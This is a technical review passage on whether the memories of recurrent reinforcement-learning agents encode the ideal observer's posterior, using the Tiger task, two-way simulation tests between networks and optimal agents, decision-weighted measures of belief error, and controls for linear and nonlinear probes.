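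Recent studies of policy-gradient agents have examined related questions but have not repeated the test with irrelevant variables. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a simulated drone has to avoid other aircraft. Linear probes on the actor's memory recovered the drone's own position (scores of 0.80 to 0.86) and its distance from the nearest intruder (0.72). The memory also retained information that was no longer available in the current observation. All of this information is useful for avoiding collisions, so the probes don't show whether the actor discarded anything.

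Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that, for a broad class of continuous control problems, an actor's memory needs only the gradient of the value function, not the full posterior. The gradient describes how much the value would change if each state variable changed slightly, and the optimal action depends on the hidden state through this gradient. A nuisance variable has no effect on value, so its entry in the gradient is zero and the memory could leave it out.

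Their experiment gives only limited evidence that reward training alone produces this reduced memory. They used PPO to train actors to bring an oscillating system to rest from partial observations, with six memory designs and ten runs of each. A linear readout of the memory explained 81% to 96% of the variation in the true state and 73% to 91% of the variation in the value gradient. For every design, the state was easier to read than the gradient. In most designs, the memory revealed no more about the gradient than a linear function of the true state would. The actors seem to have stored an estimate of the state, including any information the task did not strictly require. However, both of the system's state variables affect value, so the experiment could not test whether actors discard irrelevant variables.

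Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared recurrent policy-gradient agents with ideal observers on six kinds of task, including the Tiger problem. They report that agents trained only on reward can reach near-optimal policies without learning a compact equivalent of the posterior. To address this, they trained the memory to predict upcoming observations and rewards, which brought it closer to the posterior. Like other training on observations, this training would also favour remembering the coin's flashes in the Tiger task.

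The T-Maze would be a good place to test the actor separately. If an actor with its own network scored close to 1.28 bits while the critic approached 6.67, that would support the explanation that Q-networks store position because value depends on it. If the actor also stored its position, something other than value must be keeping it in memory.

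## Do trained agents remember less than the ideal observer, or more?

Leeftink and colleagues describe the standard reading of a recurrent policy, in which the memory compresses the history into a belief. A real memory can depart from this by losing part of the posterior, or by keeping details of the history that the posterior leaves out. The mutual information that Lambrechts and colleagues estimated can reveal only losses. Write M for the memory, H for the history and B for the posterior. Because the history determines the posterior,

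I(M; H) = I(M; B) + I(M; H | B)

They estimated the first term. The second is excess information, which is what a memory records about the history that the ideal observer's posterior does not contain.

For example, suppose a Tiger agent's memory is a single number that starts at 0. After each sound, the agent halves the number, then adds 1 if the sound came from the left or subtracts 1 if it came from the right. The memory is −0.25 after left, left, right, but 0.75 after left, right, left and 1.25 after right, left, left. In all three cases the ideal observer has k = 1 and so the same posterior. Every sequence of sounds produces a different number, so this memory loses no information. After three sounds, the memory holds 1.96 bits of information about the posterior and, on average, 0.61 bits of excess information about the order of the sounds.

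### Mapping in both directions

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) adapts a test from theoretical computer science that can detect whether a trained agent remembers less than the ideal observer, or more. The paper treats the trained network as a state machine, with its memory as the state, a rule for updating that state after each input and a rule for producing an output. It then compares the network with an optimal agent, whose state is the posterior (or a few counts that determine it) and whose output is the best prediction or action.

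One machine simulates another if a map φ from the second machine's states to the first's meets two conditions:

- Transitions: when both machines receive the same inputs, φ always sends the second machine's current state to the first's.
- Outputs: the first machine's output from φ(s) is the same as the second's from s.

If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent. Since no experimenter can check every sequence of inputs, Mikulik and colleagues use an approximate version:

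1. Feed the same histories to the network and the optimal agent, and record both states at every step.
2. Train one small network to predict the posterior from the memory, and another to predict the memory from the posterior.
3. On new histories, measure the state error, the mean squared difference between the predicted state and the actual one.
4. Let the receiving machine produce its output from the predicted state, and measure the output error, which is how far its predictions or expected reward differ from those of the original machine.

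When two cases give a map the same input, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their targets. The state error of a perfect map is therefore the variance that remains among cases with the same input. For example, a Tiger agent that stores only the size of the lead, |k|, has the same memory at k = 1 and k = −1, where the posterior for "left" is 0.85 and 0.15 respectively. The map predicts 0.5, and the state error is 0.35², or about 0.12.

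Predicting the posterior from the halving memory gives no state error. Predicting the memory from the posterior does leave an error, because after three sounds the posterior at k = 1 is the same for all three possible orders. The map therefore predicts their average memory, 0.58, which leaves a variance of 0.39.

| Direction of the map | What a high state error means | What a high output error can mean |
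|---|---|---|
| Memory to posterior | the memory lacks part of the posterior | the missing part matters for the output, or the network uses its memory badly |
| Posterior to memory | the memory separates histories that the ideal observer merges | the network's output depends on the excess, or the average memory is one it never produces |

The output error also depends on the task. In the version with the coin, an agent that stores k and forgets the lamp has a state error of 0.12 in its posterior for heads after one listen. Its output error is zero because the optimal agent would choose the same action whatever it believed about the coin.

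All of this assumes that the maps are flexible enough and have enough training data. A weak map inflates the state error in either direction.

### Networks that count more than they need to

Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks. In ten of them, the network predicted a series of observations, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Only the bandit networks learned from reward. Each episode had 20 steps and a new hidden bias or payoff. This kind of training is called meta-learning, because it adjusts the weights over many episodes and the network must adapt within an episode using only its memory.

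After training, the networks' predictions and rewards nearly matched the optimal agent's. The maps from memory to the optimal state also had low state and output errors in almost all tasks. The reverse maps had output errors that were not negligible, so the researchers concluded that the networks' memories were probably not minimal.

They give the example of a network that predicts coin flips. The optimal predictor only counts heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the network may be in a different state after each sequence. They add that training doesn't explicitly push the memory to be minimal, which agrees with the earlier calculation that reward alone need not erase an unused signal.

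The networks also had ample capacity. Mikulik and colleagues estimate that three units per layer would in principle be enough for the prediction tasks, but they used 32 because the smallest networks trained more slowly and less reliably. They used 256 for the bandit tasks.

The reverse output error is weaker evidence of excess than it seems, because the map can produce a memory that the network never has. With the halving memory, no sequence of three sounds gives 0.58, and a readout trained only on real memories could give any response to that value. The state error, by contrast, can miss excess, because the researchers first reduced each memory to the two to four directions in which it varied most. In the trained networks these directions captured 88% to 97% of the variance, so any excess in the rest was left out of the comparison.

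### Untrained networks can pass half the test

In the bandit tasks, the state error from memory to posterior was often about as low before training as after. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect, in which a large random network gives almost every history its own memory. A flexible map can then learn which posterior goes with each memory. Kuo and colleagues could also read the posterior accurately from untrained recurrent layers in their two-armed bandit.

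A flexible map can recover the posterior exactly from the halving memory, even though no one has trained that memory. Even a linear probe would explain 93% of the variation in k after three sounds, because the memory is a weighted sum of the sounds and k is their unweighted sum. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports near-optimal prediction from networks with a purely linear memory update. Trained versions of these networks also recovered the probabilities of the hidden states.

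A random memory can also be good enough to act on. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), agents solved a limited set of partially observable tasks with recurrent layers frozen at their random initial weights. Training changed only the surrounding layers, so the agents could not adjust their recurrent weights to erase excess information, and they did not need to do so to solve these tasks.

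So a successful probe is weak evidence that training taught a network to compute the posterior. *Echo of Bayes*, a 2025 workshop paper, starts from the hypothesis that learned memories carry out approximate Bayesian inference. It reports that probes of trained recurrent networks in two environments reconstructed belief distributions that closely matched the true ones. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the halving memory would also produce it. Telling the two apart would require comparing the network with its untrained version and trying to reconstruct the memory from the posterior.

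Untrained networks fail other parts of the comparison. Mikulik and colleagues found that the structure of untrained networks did not resemble the optimal agent's once outputs were included. Similarly, Hennig and colleagues found that the way memory changed over time resembled beliefs in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

### Reward-trained agents on six kinds of task

Kuo and colleagues applied the two-way test to a wider range of problems:

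- **Two-armed bandit:** each lever has a fixed, unknown chance of paying out.
- **Dynamic bandit:** each lever's chance of paying out switches at random between two values.
- **Tiger:** sounds are correct with probability 0.8 or 0.7.
- **Dynamic Tiger:** the tiger also changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step.
- **Oracle bandit:** one of ten levers pays 5 and the others pay 1, while an eleventh pays less but reveals which lever is best.
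- **Latent goal cart:** a cart on a track must find a hidden goal at +1 or −1, using noisy information about its distance.

The reward-trained agent, a standard design called RL², has a recurrent layer of 256 units that feeds a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units. Further layers use the bottleneck's output to compute action probabilities and estimate future reward. The comparison agent has layers of the same sizes, plus networks that predict the next observation and reward. Its recurrent layer is trained only on these predictions, not to maximize reward.

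Kuo and colleagues used histories produced by the optimal agent, so they tested memory in the situations that optimal play leads to. Mikulik and colleagues had used the trained network's own histories for the bandits. The table gives the reward-trained agent's state errors, averaged over at least five training runs and multiplied by 100.

| Task | Bottleneck to posterior | Posterior to bottleneck | Recurrent layer to posterior | Posterior to recurrent layer |
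|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 5.38 | 1.19 | 11.43 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical levers | 0.19 | 2.38 | 0.03 | 10.26 |
| Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.08 | 8.04 | 0.03 | 24.95 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.04 | 6.27 | 0.01 | 29.50 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 51.29 | 0.51 | 53.72 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 30.51 | 0.64 | 36.02 |

The agent came close to the optimal return in every task except the oracle bandit. In both Tiger tasks, its recurrent layer determined the posterior almost perfectly. If the errors are in plain probabilities, 0.03 in the table corresponds to a typical error of 1.7 percentage points. The large errors occur when predicting the recurrent layer's state from the posterior, so the agent's memory differs from the ideal observer's mainly by holding extra information.

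The errors in the two directions have different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. But each recurrent unit's activity lies between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1. If the researchers did not rescale the activity first, an average error of 0.25 in the Tiger task is at least a quarter of the layer's variance. Apart from any error due to an imperfect map, at least that much of the variation would be among histories with the same posterior.

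A lack of information about the tiger does not explain the agent's failures either. In the hardest Tiger task, where the tiger moves and each sound is 70% accurate, the reward-trained agent fell short of the optimal return even though its recurrent layer had a state error of only 0.03 in the table's units.

The predictive agent's bottleneck was more compact in this direction, with a state error of 2.92 on the Tiger task at accuracy 0.8, compared with 8.04 for the reward-trained agent. But both agents carry information from step to step in their recurrent layers, where the predictive agent's error was 28.31, slightly above the reward-trained agent's 24.95. In the two-armed bandit, the predictive agent's recurrent error was nearly twice the reward-trained agent's. Predictive training produced a compact summary for the policy to read, but did not consistently remove excess information from the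 recurrent layer.

This distinction also helps explain why, in the two-armed bandit, the reward-trained agent's bottleneck predicted the posterior less accurately than its recurrent layer did. The bottleneck only has to support the current action and value estimate, so it can drop details that will matter later, as long as the recurrent layer keeps them.

### The oracle bandit

In the oracle bandit, the eleventh lever is the oracle. Its payout is a tenth of the best lever's number, so a payout of 0.3 means lever 3 is best. An episode has six pulls, and the optimal agent pulls the oracle once and then the best lever five times. The reward-trained agent learned to pull the oracle first but did not consistently use the information from it.

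Its bottleneck had high state errors in both directions. The posterior here consists of ten probabilities, one for each ordinary lever. After the oracle's answer, one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. A memory with no information about the answer would do best by assigning 0.1 to each lever, for a mean squared error of

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

The bottleneck's error was 0.0645, so on average it retained little about which lever was best. The result varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.051).

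The recurrent layer's error was only 0.0051, so the answer was mostly available in memory, but much of it was lost before it reached the layers that choose the action. The recurrent layer's output error was high, at 0.22, which means that an optimal agent reading the same memory would have earned a noticeably different reward.

Kuo and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation learning was inadequate. The errors place the problem after the recurrent layer, which had recorded the oracle's payout, as even an untrained layer might. Training had not produced a reliable way to turn that number into a choice of lever. An experimenter who probed only the recurrent layer would therefore find a nearly correct posterior, even though the agent plays badly.

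### When the posterior is not the smallest useful memory

Some of the information that the comparison counts as excess is useful. In the latent goal cart, the optimal agent's recorded state is a single number, the probability that the goal is at +1. To choose a velocity, an agent also needs the cart's position, which it observes directly. A network that records the position will have a high error from posterior to memory even if it records nothing unnecessary. This may be why the predictive agent's bottleneck also had its largest error on this task, 13.16.

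Like position in the maze, the number of steps left in a fixed-length episode affects the reward still to come. The reward-trained agent had to estimate that reward, so keeping track of time would help even where the posterior doesn't include time.

The posterior can also contain more than the agent needs. Kuo and colleagues call it the minimally sufficient statistic of the history. This is true for prediction if any difference between two posteriors would eventually change what the agent should predict. In the coin-flip tasks, for instance, the agent should make the same next prediction after one head and one tail as after two of each, but different predictions after one more flip. The claim is not true in general for control, as the coin in the Tiger task shows.

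An agent that stored only k would play optimally but fail the equivalence test, because k alone does not determine the posterior for heads. An agent that stored both k and c would pass. Equivalence to the ideal observer is therefore a stricter standard than optimal play for an agent trained on reward.

The tasks in these two studies gave agents little they could harmlessly forget, because most of each posterior mattered for reward. One version of the dynamic bandit is close to an exception, since the second lever's state is redrawn at random at every step. A payout from that lever is evidence about its present state but not its next one, so an agent can forget the payout immediately. Even there, irrelevant evidence never builds up as it does with the lamp.

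An agent can also remember more than the ideal observer in some respects and less in others. A Tiger agent that stored k and the latest sound but forgot the coin would have state errors in both directions and still play perfectly.

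## How can a poor belief be told from a partial belief that is enough for the task?

In the Tiger task, an agent that forgets the coin and an agent that miscounts the sounds both fail a comparison with the ideal observer, but only the one that miscounts can lose reward. If it does, it has a poor belief, meaning that its memory lacks or distorts a part of the posterior that the task needs. The agent that forgets the coin has a task-sufficient partial belief, because it loses no reward by forgetting it. The distance between an agent's belief and the exact posterior is not a reliable way to tell the two apart, because an error that is larger by this measure can lose less reward than a smaller one.

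### Three decoding errors

Suppose a probe decodes a belief b̂ from an agent's memory, and the agent acts optimally on b̂. The usual measure of its distance from the exact posterior b is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σₛ b(s) ln [ b(s) / b̂(s) ]

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. To work out how much reward an error loses, we also need to know the belief at which the best action changes. In the Tiger task, this happens when the posterior probability that the tiger is behind one door is about 0.983. Above that value the agent should open the other door, and below it listen again.

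| Quantity | Exact posterior | Decoded belief | Divergence (nats) | Effect on the next action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | 0.9945 | 0.5 | 0.66 | none | 0 |
| Tiger is on the left | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.087 | none | 0 |
| Tiger is on the left | 0.9945 | 0.970 | 0.016 | listens instead of opening | 0.82 |

The smallest divergence loses the most reward. An agent that decodes 0.9945 as 0.970 is off by only 2.5 percentage points, but opening is the better choice only above 0.983. The agent therefore listens, which is worth 8.58, when opening is worth 9.40. The error about the coin is about 40 times larger in nats but doesn't affect the agent's action or reward.

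A belief's distance from the true posterior can also be a poor guide to whether a missing correlation matters for the task. Poupart and Boutilier describe a machine that stamps two parts and may have a fault that affects both. Suppose the fault is present half the time and ruins every part. The parts are then both good or both bad, each with probability 0.5. A belief that treats them as independent assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations, a divergence of 0.69 nats. If the agent processes the parts separately, this error does not reduce its reward, because the belief still gives each part the correct 0.5 probability of being bad. If the agent assembles them into one product that needs two good parts, it will estimate the probability of success as 0.25 instead of 0.5.

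Poupart and Boutilier extend the example to four parts. The fault has a stronger effect on the two parts that the factory processes separately than on the two that it processes together. A designer who minimized divergence would tend to preserve the stronger correlation, while one who cared about reward would preserve the weaker one.

A better score compares actions. The decision-weighted score of a decoded belief is

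L(b, b̂) = maxₐ Q(b, a) − Q(b, â)

where â is the best action for b̂. Both terms use the exact posterior b, because it determines what the agent can actually expect to earn. The last column of the table gives this score.

The score is zero until an error is large enough to change the choice. As Meng and colleagues point out, a more accurate estimate therefore need not reduce regret. At k = 0 in the Tiger task, any decoded belief between 0.017 and 0.983 scores zero.

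### An error that costs nothing until later

An error that scores zero at one step may still be harmful at another. Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.7 that the tiger is on the left, when the exact value is 0.5, and then applies Bayes' rule correctly to every sound. The table shows its belief as it hears more sounds from the left.

| Net sounds from the left | Exact posterior for left | Agent's belief | Divergence (nats) | Agent's action |
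|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.087 | listens |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.930 | 0.037 | listens |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.008 | opens the right-hand door |

The agent opens one sound too early and loses 1.17. If the sounds come from the right instead, it still waits for a lead of three, because at a lead of two its belief for the right is only 0.932. It opens early in 51% of episodes, so its regret per episode is 0.51 × 1.17, or 0.60. The decision-weighted score is zero in the first two rows, and the divergence is smallest when the agent makes its mistake.

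Divergence shrinks here even though the agent never corrects its error. Starting at 0.7 multiplies the odds for "left" by 2.33, which is about half the evidence that one sound provides, and every later update preserves that factor. As the evidence pushes both beliefs towards certainty, the factor changes the probabilities less, but it can still push the agent's belief above 0.983.

*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) shows when errors of this kind do fade. It proves that a new observation never increases the divergence on average, and that each change in the hidden state multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − m. The mixing rate m measures how weakly the next hidden state depends on the current one. It is the smallest total probability that the next-state distributions from any two starting states have in common.

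The tiger in the basic task never moves, so m is zero and the theorem does not guarantee that the divergence shrinks. In the version Kuo and colleagues used, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step. The overlap is 0.1 for each side, so m = 0.2 and each step removes at least 20% of the divergence, which makes old errors matter less. For example, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.5 and 0.66 after one move, and the divergence falls from 0.087 to 0.054.

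This result keeps the belief close to the posterior, but closeness is hard to convert into reward. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) bounds the expected error in the value function by

2R / (1 − γ)² × √(2ε / η)

Here R is the largest absolute reward, ε is the limit on the divergence caused by simplifying the belief, and η is a mixing rate. With R = 100, γ = 0.95, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.016, the bound is 32,000, but the best and worst conceivable totals differ by only 2,200. Poupart and Boutilier expected such bounds to be of little practical use, because they assume that an error of a given size has the worst possible effect.

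Their own method compares whole plans. A plan specifies the next action and what to do after each later observation, and its loss is how far its value falls below that of the best plan under the exact posterior. For the agent that starts at 0.7, this loss is 0.60 from the outset, even though its next action is correct. For the agent that mistakes 0.9945 for 0.970, the loss rises from 0.82 to 0.97 if it continues as though the lower belief were correct. The coin error still causes no loss.

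The agent may also make a new error at the next step and switch plans again. Poupart and Boutilier account for this by finding every plan that repeated errors could lead to and bounding the loss from the worst one, which takes a lot of computation. *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) finds approximations much faster, but its bounds are looser. It reports that the resulting decisions were rarely worse.

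An experimenter who can watch the agent play does not need a bound. At each step, let bₜ be the exact posterior, aₜ the agent's actual action and V(bₜ) the value of the best action. The loss at that step is

ℓₜ = V(bₜ) − Q(bₜ, aₜ)

Q(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward at this step plus the expected value of V(bₜ₊₁). When we add up the losses over an episode, each later V therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains is the value of the starting belief minus the expected total reward:

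J* − J = E[ Σₜ ℓₜ ]

Regret is therefore the sum of the losses at each step, averaged over the episodes that the agent produces. A score from a single step leaves out the losses at all other steps.

### Sorting the posterior by what the task needs

The regret shows how much reward the agent loses, but not whether its memory causes the loss. To find out, the experimenter can divide the posterior into the parts needed for action, the parts needed only for value, and the rest. The task must be small enough to solve exactly.

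1. **Compute the exact posterior and Q** after every history in the test set.
2. **Group posteriors by action.** Start by putting posteriors with the same best action together. Then split any group in which the same observation leads to different groups, and repeat until no group needs splitting.
3. **Group them by value.** Do the same, but start from posteriors that have the same Q for every action.
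4. **Probe for each part separately.** Train one probe to identify the action group. Among histories in the same action group, train another to identify the value group. Among histories in the same value group, train a third to recover the rest of the posterior.
5. **Test for excess information.** Among histories with the same posterior, check whether the memory still distinguishes them.
6. **Measure regret** over whole episodes and compare it with the probe results.

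In the Tiger task, step 2 starts with three groups: open right, open left and listen. At k = 2 or k = −2, one more sound can lead the agent to open a door, so each of these counts splits off from "listen", making five groups. The next round separates k = 1, 0 and −1, because one sound can take k = 1 to 2 and k = −1 to −2. This gives the seven counts that an action-sufficient memory needs. Step 3 also separates the two values of the card, and neither step separates posteriors that differ only about the coin.

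The probes in step 4 compare histories within a group because one part of the posterior may predict another. In the version where the coin usually shows heads when the tiger is on the left, an agent that is sure the tiger is there can predict heads with 90% accuracy without remembering any flashes. The experimenter removes this shortcut by comparing only histories with the same evidence about the tiger.

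Mutual information divides in the same way. With M for the memory, H for the history, B for the posterior, A for its action group and W for its value group,

I(M; H) = I(M; A) + I(M; W | A) + I(M; B | W) + I(M; H | B)

The last term is the excess information. In a Tiger task with both the card and the coin, the history after two listens contains 4.64 bits:

| Part | What it contains | Bits available |
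|---|---|---|
| Action group | net count of sounds, k | 1.56 |
| Added by the value group | reward multiplier | 1.00 |
| Rest of the posterior | net count of flashes, c | 1.56 |
| Beyond the posterior | order of the sounds and flashes | 0.51 |

An agent that stores only k keeps 1.56 of the posterior's 4.13 bits (38%) and can play with no regret. An agent that stores the card and all the flashes but none of the sounds keeps 62%, yet it can do no better than open a door at random, so it earns −67.5 on average instead of 7.74. The second agent would still rank higher on a single score for the whole posterior.

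### Reading the probes together with the regret

Each combination of probe results and regret points to a different explanation.

| Result of the probes | Regret | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Action group recovered, other parts of the posterior missing | none | task-sufficient partial belief |
| Action group missing or distorted | positive, arising where the group is wrong | poor belief |
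| Histories with the same posterior still distinguishable | any | excess information, possibly alongside any other pattern |
| Action group recovered | positive | the agent uses an adequate memory badly |
| Action group missing | none | the probe failed, or the test did not require the distinction |

The GRU networks of Lambrechts and colleagues resemble the first row, because they solved the maze while losing information about the random walks. The match is only approximate, because the researchers split the posterior by variable but did not separate position in the corridor, which matters for value, from the treasure's direction, which matters for action. The BRC network with four random walks looks more like the second row, because it gained no information about the maze and stayed far from the optimal return.

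In Kuo and colleagues' oracle bandit, the explanation depends on which part of the reward-trained agent's network the experimenter treats as the memory. Probing the recurrent layer, which recorded most of the oracle's answer, puts the agent in the fourth row. Probing the bottleneck, which had lost most of the answer, puts it in the second row.

When an agent loses reward, the decoded belief helps to locate the cause. At each step, the loss divides into two parts:

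ℓₜ = [ V(bₜ) − Q(bₜ, âₜ) ] + [ Q(bₜ, âₜ) − Q(bₜ, aₜ) ]

The first bracket is the loss from the decoded belief, and the second is the loss from departing from the best action for that belief. Two Tiger agents can behave identically but split their losses differently. The impatient agent has the correct belief of 0.970 at k = 2 but opens a door too early. An overconfident agent assumes the sounds are 90% reliable, so its belief at k = 2 is 0.988, and it opens a door because that would be the right decision at 0.988. Both have a regret of 1.17, which falls entirely in the second bracket for the impatient agent and entirely in the first for the overconfident agent.

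The second bracket can also be negative, which means the agent chose a better action than the one implied by its decoded belief. If this happens often, the probe is probably decoding the memory incorrectly.

### Ties, imperfect policies and the choice of benchmark

When two actions are equally good, an agent can choose differently from the ideal observer without losing reward, so the experimenter should compare the agent's choice with the full set of best actions. Ties can also allow more than one smallest grouping of histories. Suppose action x is best after one history, x and y are equally good after a second, and y is best after a third. The second history can share a memory with either of the others, but the first and third need different memories. This gives two equally small groupings, and an agent can always choose a best action with either one.

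The test should allow a tolerance for near ties. Nayebi labels each bet "yes", "no" or, when its probability is close to one half, undecided, and requires a memory to separate two histories only when some bet is "yes" after one and "no" after the other. An experimenter can similarly accept any action whose value is within, say, 0.1 of the best. Because regret is the sum of the losses at each step, the accepted choices add at most 0.1 times the average number of decisions per episode to it, or about 0.5 for a Tiger agent that makes five decisions.

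An agent with a perfect memory may still lose reward because it acts partly at random. Kuo and colleagues trained their Tiger agents with an entropy bonus of weight 0.3, which rewards such randomness. In the basic Tiger task, an agent that opens a door on its first move in 1% of episodes loses 50.16 each time, or 0.50 per episode on average. The agent with the distorted starting belief loses only slightly more. Having the agent take its most probable action at each step during evaluation removes this source of regret.

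The benchmark must be the ideal observer, because an agent that could see the hidden state would set an impossible standard. In the Tiger task, even the optimal listener falls 4.84 short of an agent that sees the state. Meng and colleagues call this kind of shortfall irreducible because better memory cannot remove it.

They also show that uncertainty about the state often has no such effect. In half of their simulated cases, the observations left two orientations of the object possible. The two orientations required different actions in only 27% of those ambiguous cases, or 30% under shifted conditions. In the rest, the agent could choose the best action without knowing the orientation.

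### Rare histories and losses too small to see

A serious fault may contribute little to average regret if it appears only after rare histories. Suppose a Tiger agent plays optimally for 13 sounds and then, if still undecided, opens the door on the side where it has heard fewer sounds. An optimal agent is still undecided after 13 sounds in about one episode in 320, always with one side ahead by a single sound. Opening then loses 12.66, but the average regret is only 0.04 per episode.

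Total reward is a poor way to detect such a loss. An optimal agent earns between 3 and 7 in most episodes but still meets the tiger in 0.55% of them, so the standard deviation is about 8.4. An experimenter would need roughly 180,000 episodes for a difference of 0.04 to reach two standard errors. Adding up the losses ℓₜ instead takes only about 1,300 episodes, because these losses depend on the agent's choice, not on where the tiger was, and are zero in every episode without the fault.

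Small losses also occur in practice. Meng and colleagues tested a rule that used only the average end point of each action and ignored its spread. The rule's choice differed from the optimal one in 0.61% of 38,400 cases, and its average excess regret across all cases was 0.0028. In the cases where the choices differed, the excess regret averaged about 0.46, which is more than the average irreducible regret of 0.33 in the same test.

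The experimenter can also supply rare histories directly, such as 13 sounds that leave a lead of one. This tests the memory more thoroughly, but the experimenter must weight the result by how often the agent meets such histories before counting it as regret. Histories from the optimal agent's play can't replace the agent's own, because a mistake can lead to situations that optimal play avoids.

In Kuo and colleagues' hardest Tiger task, the reward-trained agent fell short of the optimal return. But its output error on histories from optimal play was only about 0.02, no larger than in the easier moving-tiger task, where the agent did well. The agent may have lost reward after histories that the comparison did not include, although the measure could also have been too coarse to detect the problem.

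When a sample shows no loss, the experimenter should report how large a loss it could have missed. If a fault does not appear in n independent episodes, its true frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 episodes without a lapse, the agent could still lose 12.66 in up to 0.3% of episodes, for a regret of 0.038. The experimenter could then call the partial belief task-sufficient only to within 0.038, and only for faults that each reduce the reward by no more than 12.66.

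## Is the missing information absent, hidden from the probe, or unused?

If a probe finds no information about the coin in a Tiger agent's memory, the agent may have dropped the information or stored it in a form that the probe cannot read. If the probe finds the information, the agent may still ignore it when choosing an action. An agent that plays optimally has no regret in any of these cases, so regret can't distinguish them. The experimenter has to test the probe, then change the memory and see what the agent does.

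### When a probe finds nothing

A linear probe can miss information that the memory stores exactly. Suppose that after one listen a memory contains two numbers, k and k × c. Here k is 1 after a sound from the left and −1 after a sound from the right, and c is 1 for a gold flash and −1 for a silver one. No weighted sum of the two numbers predicts the colour better than guessing. But multiplying them gives c exactly, because k² = 1, and a small nonlinear network can learn to multiply them. If the linear probe fails and the nonlinear one succeeds on new episodes, the memory contained the information.

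A nonlinear probe usually needs more training data than a linear one, so the experimenter should train it on increasing amounts and plot the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest amount, the probe's failure is little evidence about what the memory contains. Even a flat score only limits how much information the probe could have missed. With 10,000 independent test episodes, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the test could easily fail to distinguish a probe whose true accuracy is 50.5% from guessing.

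The score also depends on which part of the network and which episodes the experimenter uses. *ALER* (2026) probes an agent with several internal memory stores in a T-maze, where extra rules can change which turn the first cue calls for. With three rules combined, scores for the required turn ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 across the probed sites. Using only successful episodes raised the highest score to 0.87. This rise may not mean that the memory tracked the rules better in those episodes. When the agent succeeds, the turn it takes is the required turn, so a probe that reads only the agent's intended move is scored as if it had read the correct answer.

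### Making the variable matter

A positive control shows whether a probe can find the coin when an agent does remember it. The experimenter adds a bet to the Tiger task. After opening a door, the agent guesses how the coin landed and receives 1 if it is right. The experimenter keeps the sounds, flashes and network architecture the same and retrains the network from the same initial weights.

The bet is too small to change when the agent should open a door. At k = 3, opening beats listening by 0.82, while further flashes could raise the expected reward from the bet by at most 0.15. An agent that forgets the flashes wins half its bets, and one that counts them wins about 95%. The agent's guesses therefore show, without a probe, whether it remembers the coin.

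| Probe on the original agent | Probe on the retrained agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| coin not found | coin found | the original agent dropped the coin, or stored it differently |
| coin not found | coin not found, although the agent wins its bets | the probe is inadequate |
| coin found | coin found equally well | reward is not what keeps the coin in memory |

If the retrained agent wins only half its bets, it never learned to use the flashes, and the control is uninformative. Even if the control succeeds, the probe could still miss information about the coin in the original network, because reward may lead the retrained network to store that information in a simpler form than the original did.

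Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a similar comparison with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on ordinary data and others on data in which a grammatical property never varied. In one dataset, for example, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then probed both kinds of network for the property on new sentences. The probes were 72% to 83% accurate, against 50% for guessing, and making the property useless lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

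Much of this information came from word representations the networks received before training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word representations instead, accuracy on tense fell from between 75% and 84% to between 60% and 63%. These networks were sentence classifiers and didn't have to carry information through an episode. But the memory of any agent built on a pretrained network may likewise contain information about the coin for reasons unrelated to the reward.

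### When a probe finds too much

A flexible probe may predict the coin correctly by memorising labels rather than by decoding the coin from the agent's memory. The coin stays the same throughout an episode, so if steps from one episode appear in both the training and test data, the probe can match a test step to its episode and output the label it was trained on. The experimenter can check for this leak by giving each episode a random label and retraining the probe. Test accuracy above 50% shows that the leak exists, and putting all of an episode's steps in either the training set or the test set removes it.

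Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a stricter check for language models. They trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from the model's internal representation of it. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

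| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can also memorize nearly arbitrary labels. Dropout, a popular way to restrain such probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Using smaller hidden layers did, as did training on less data in the part-of-speech task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

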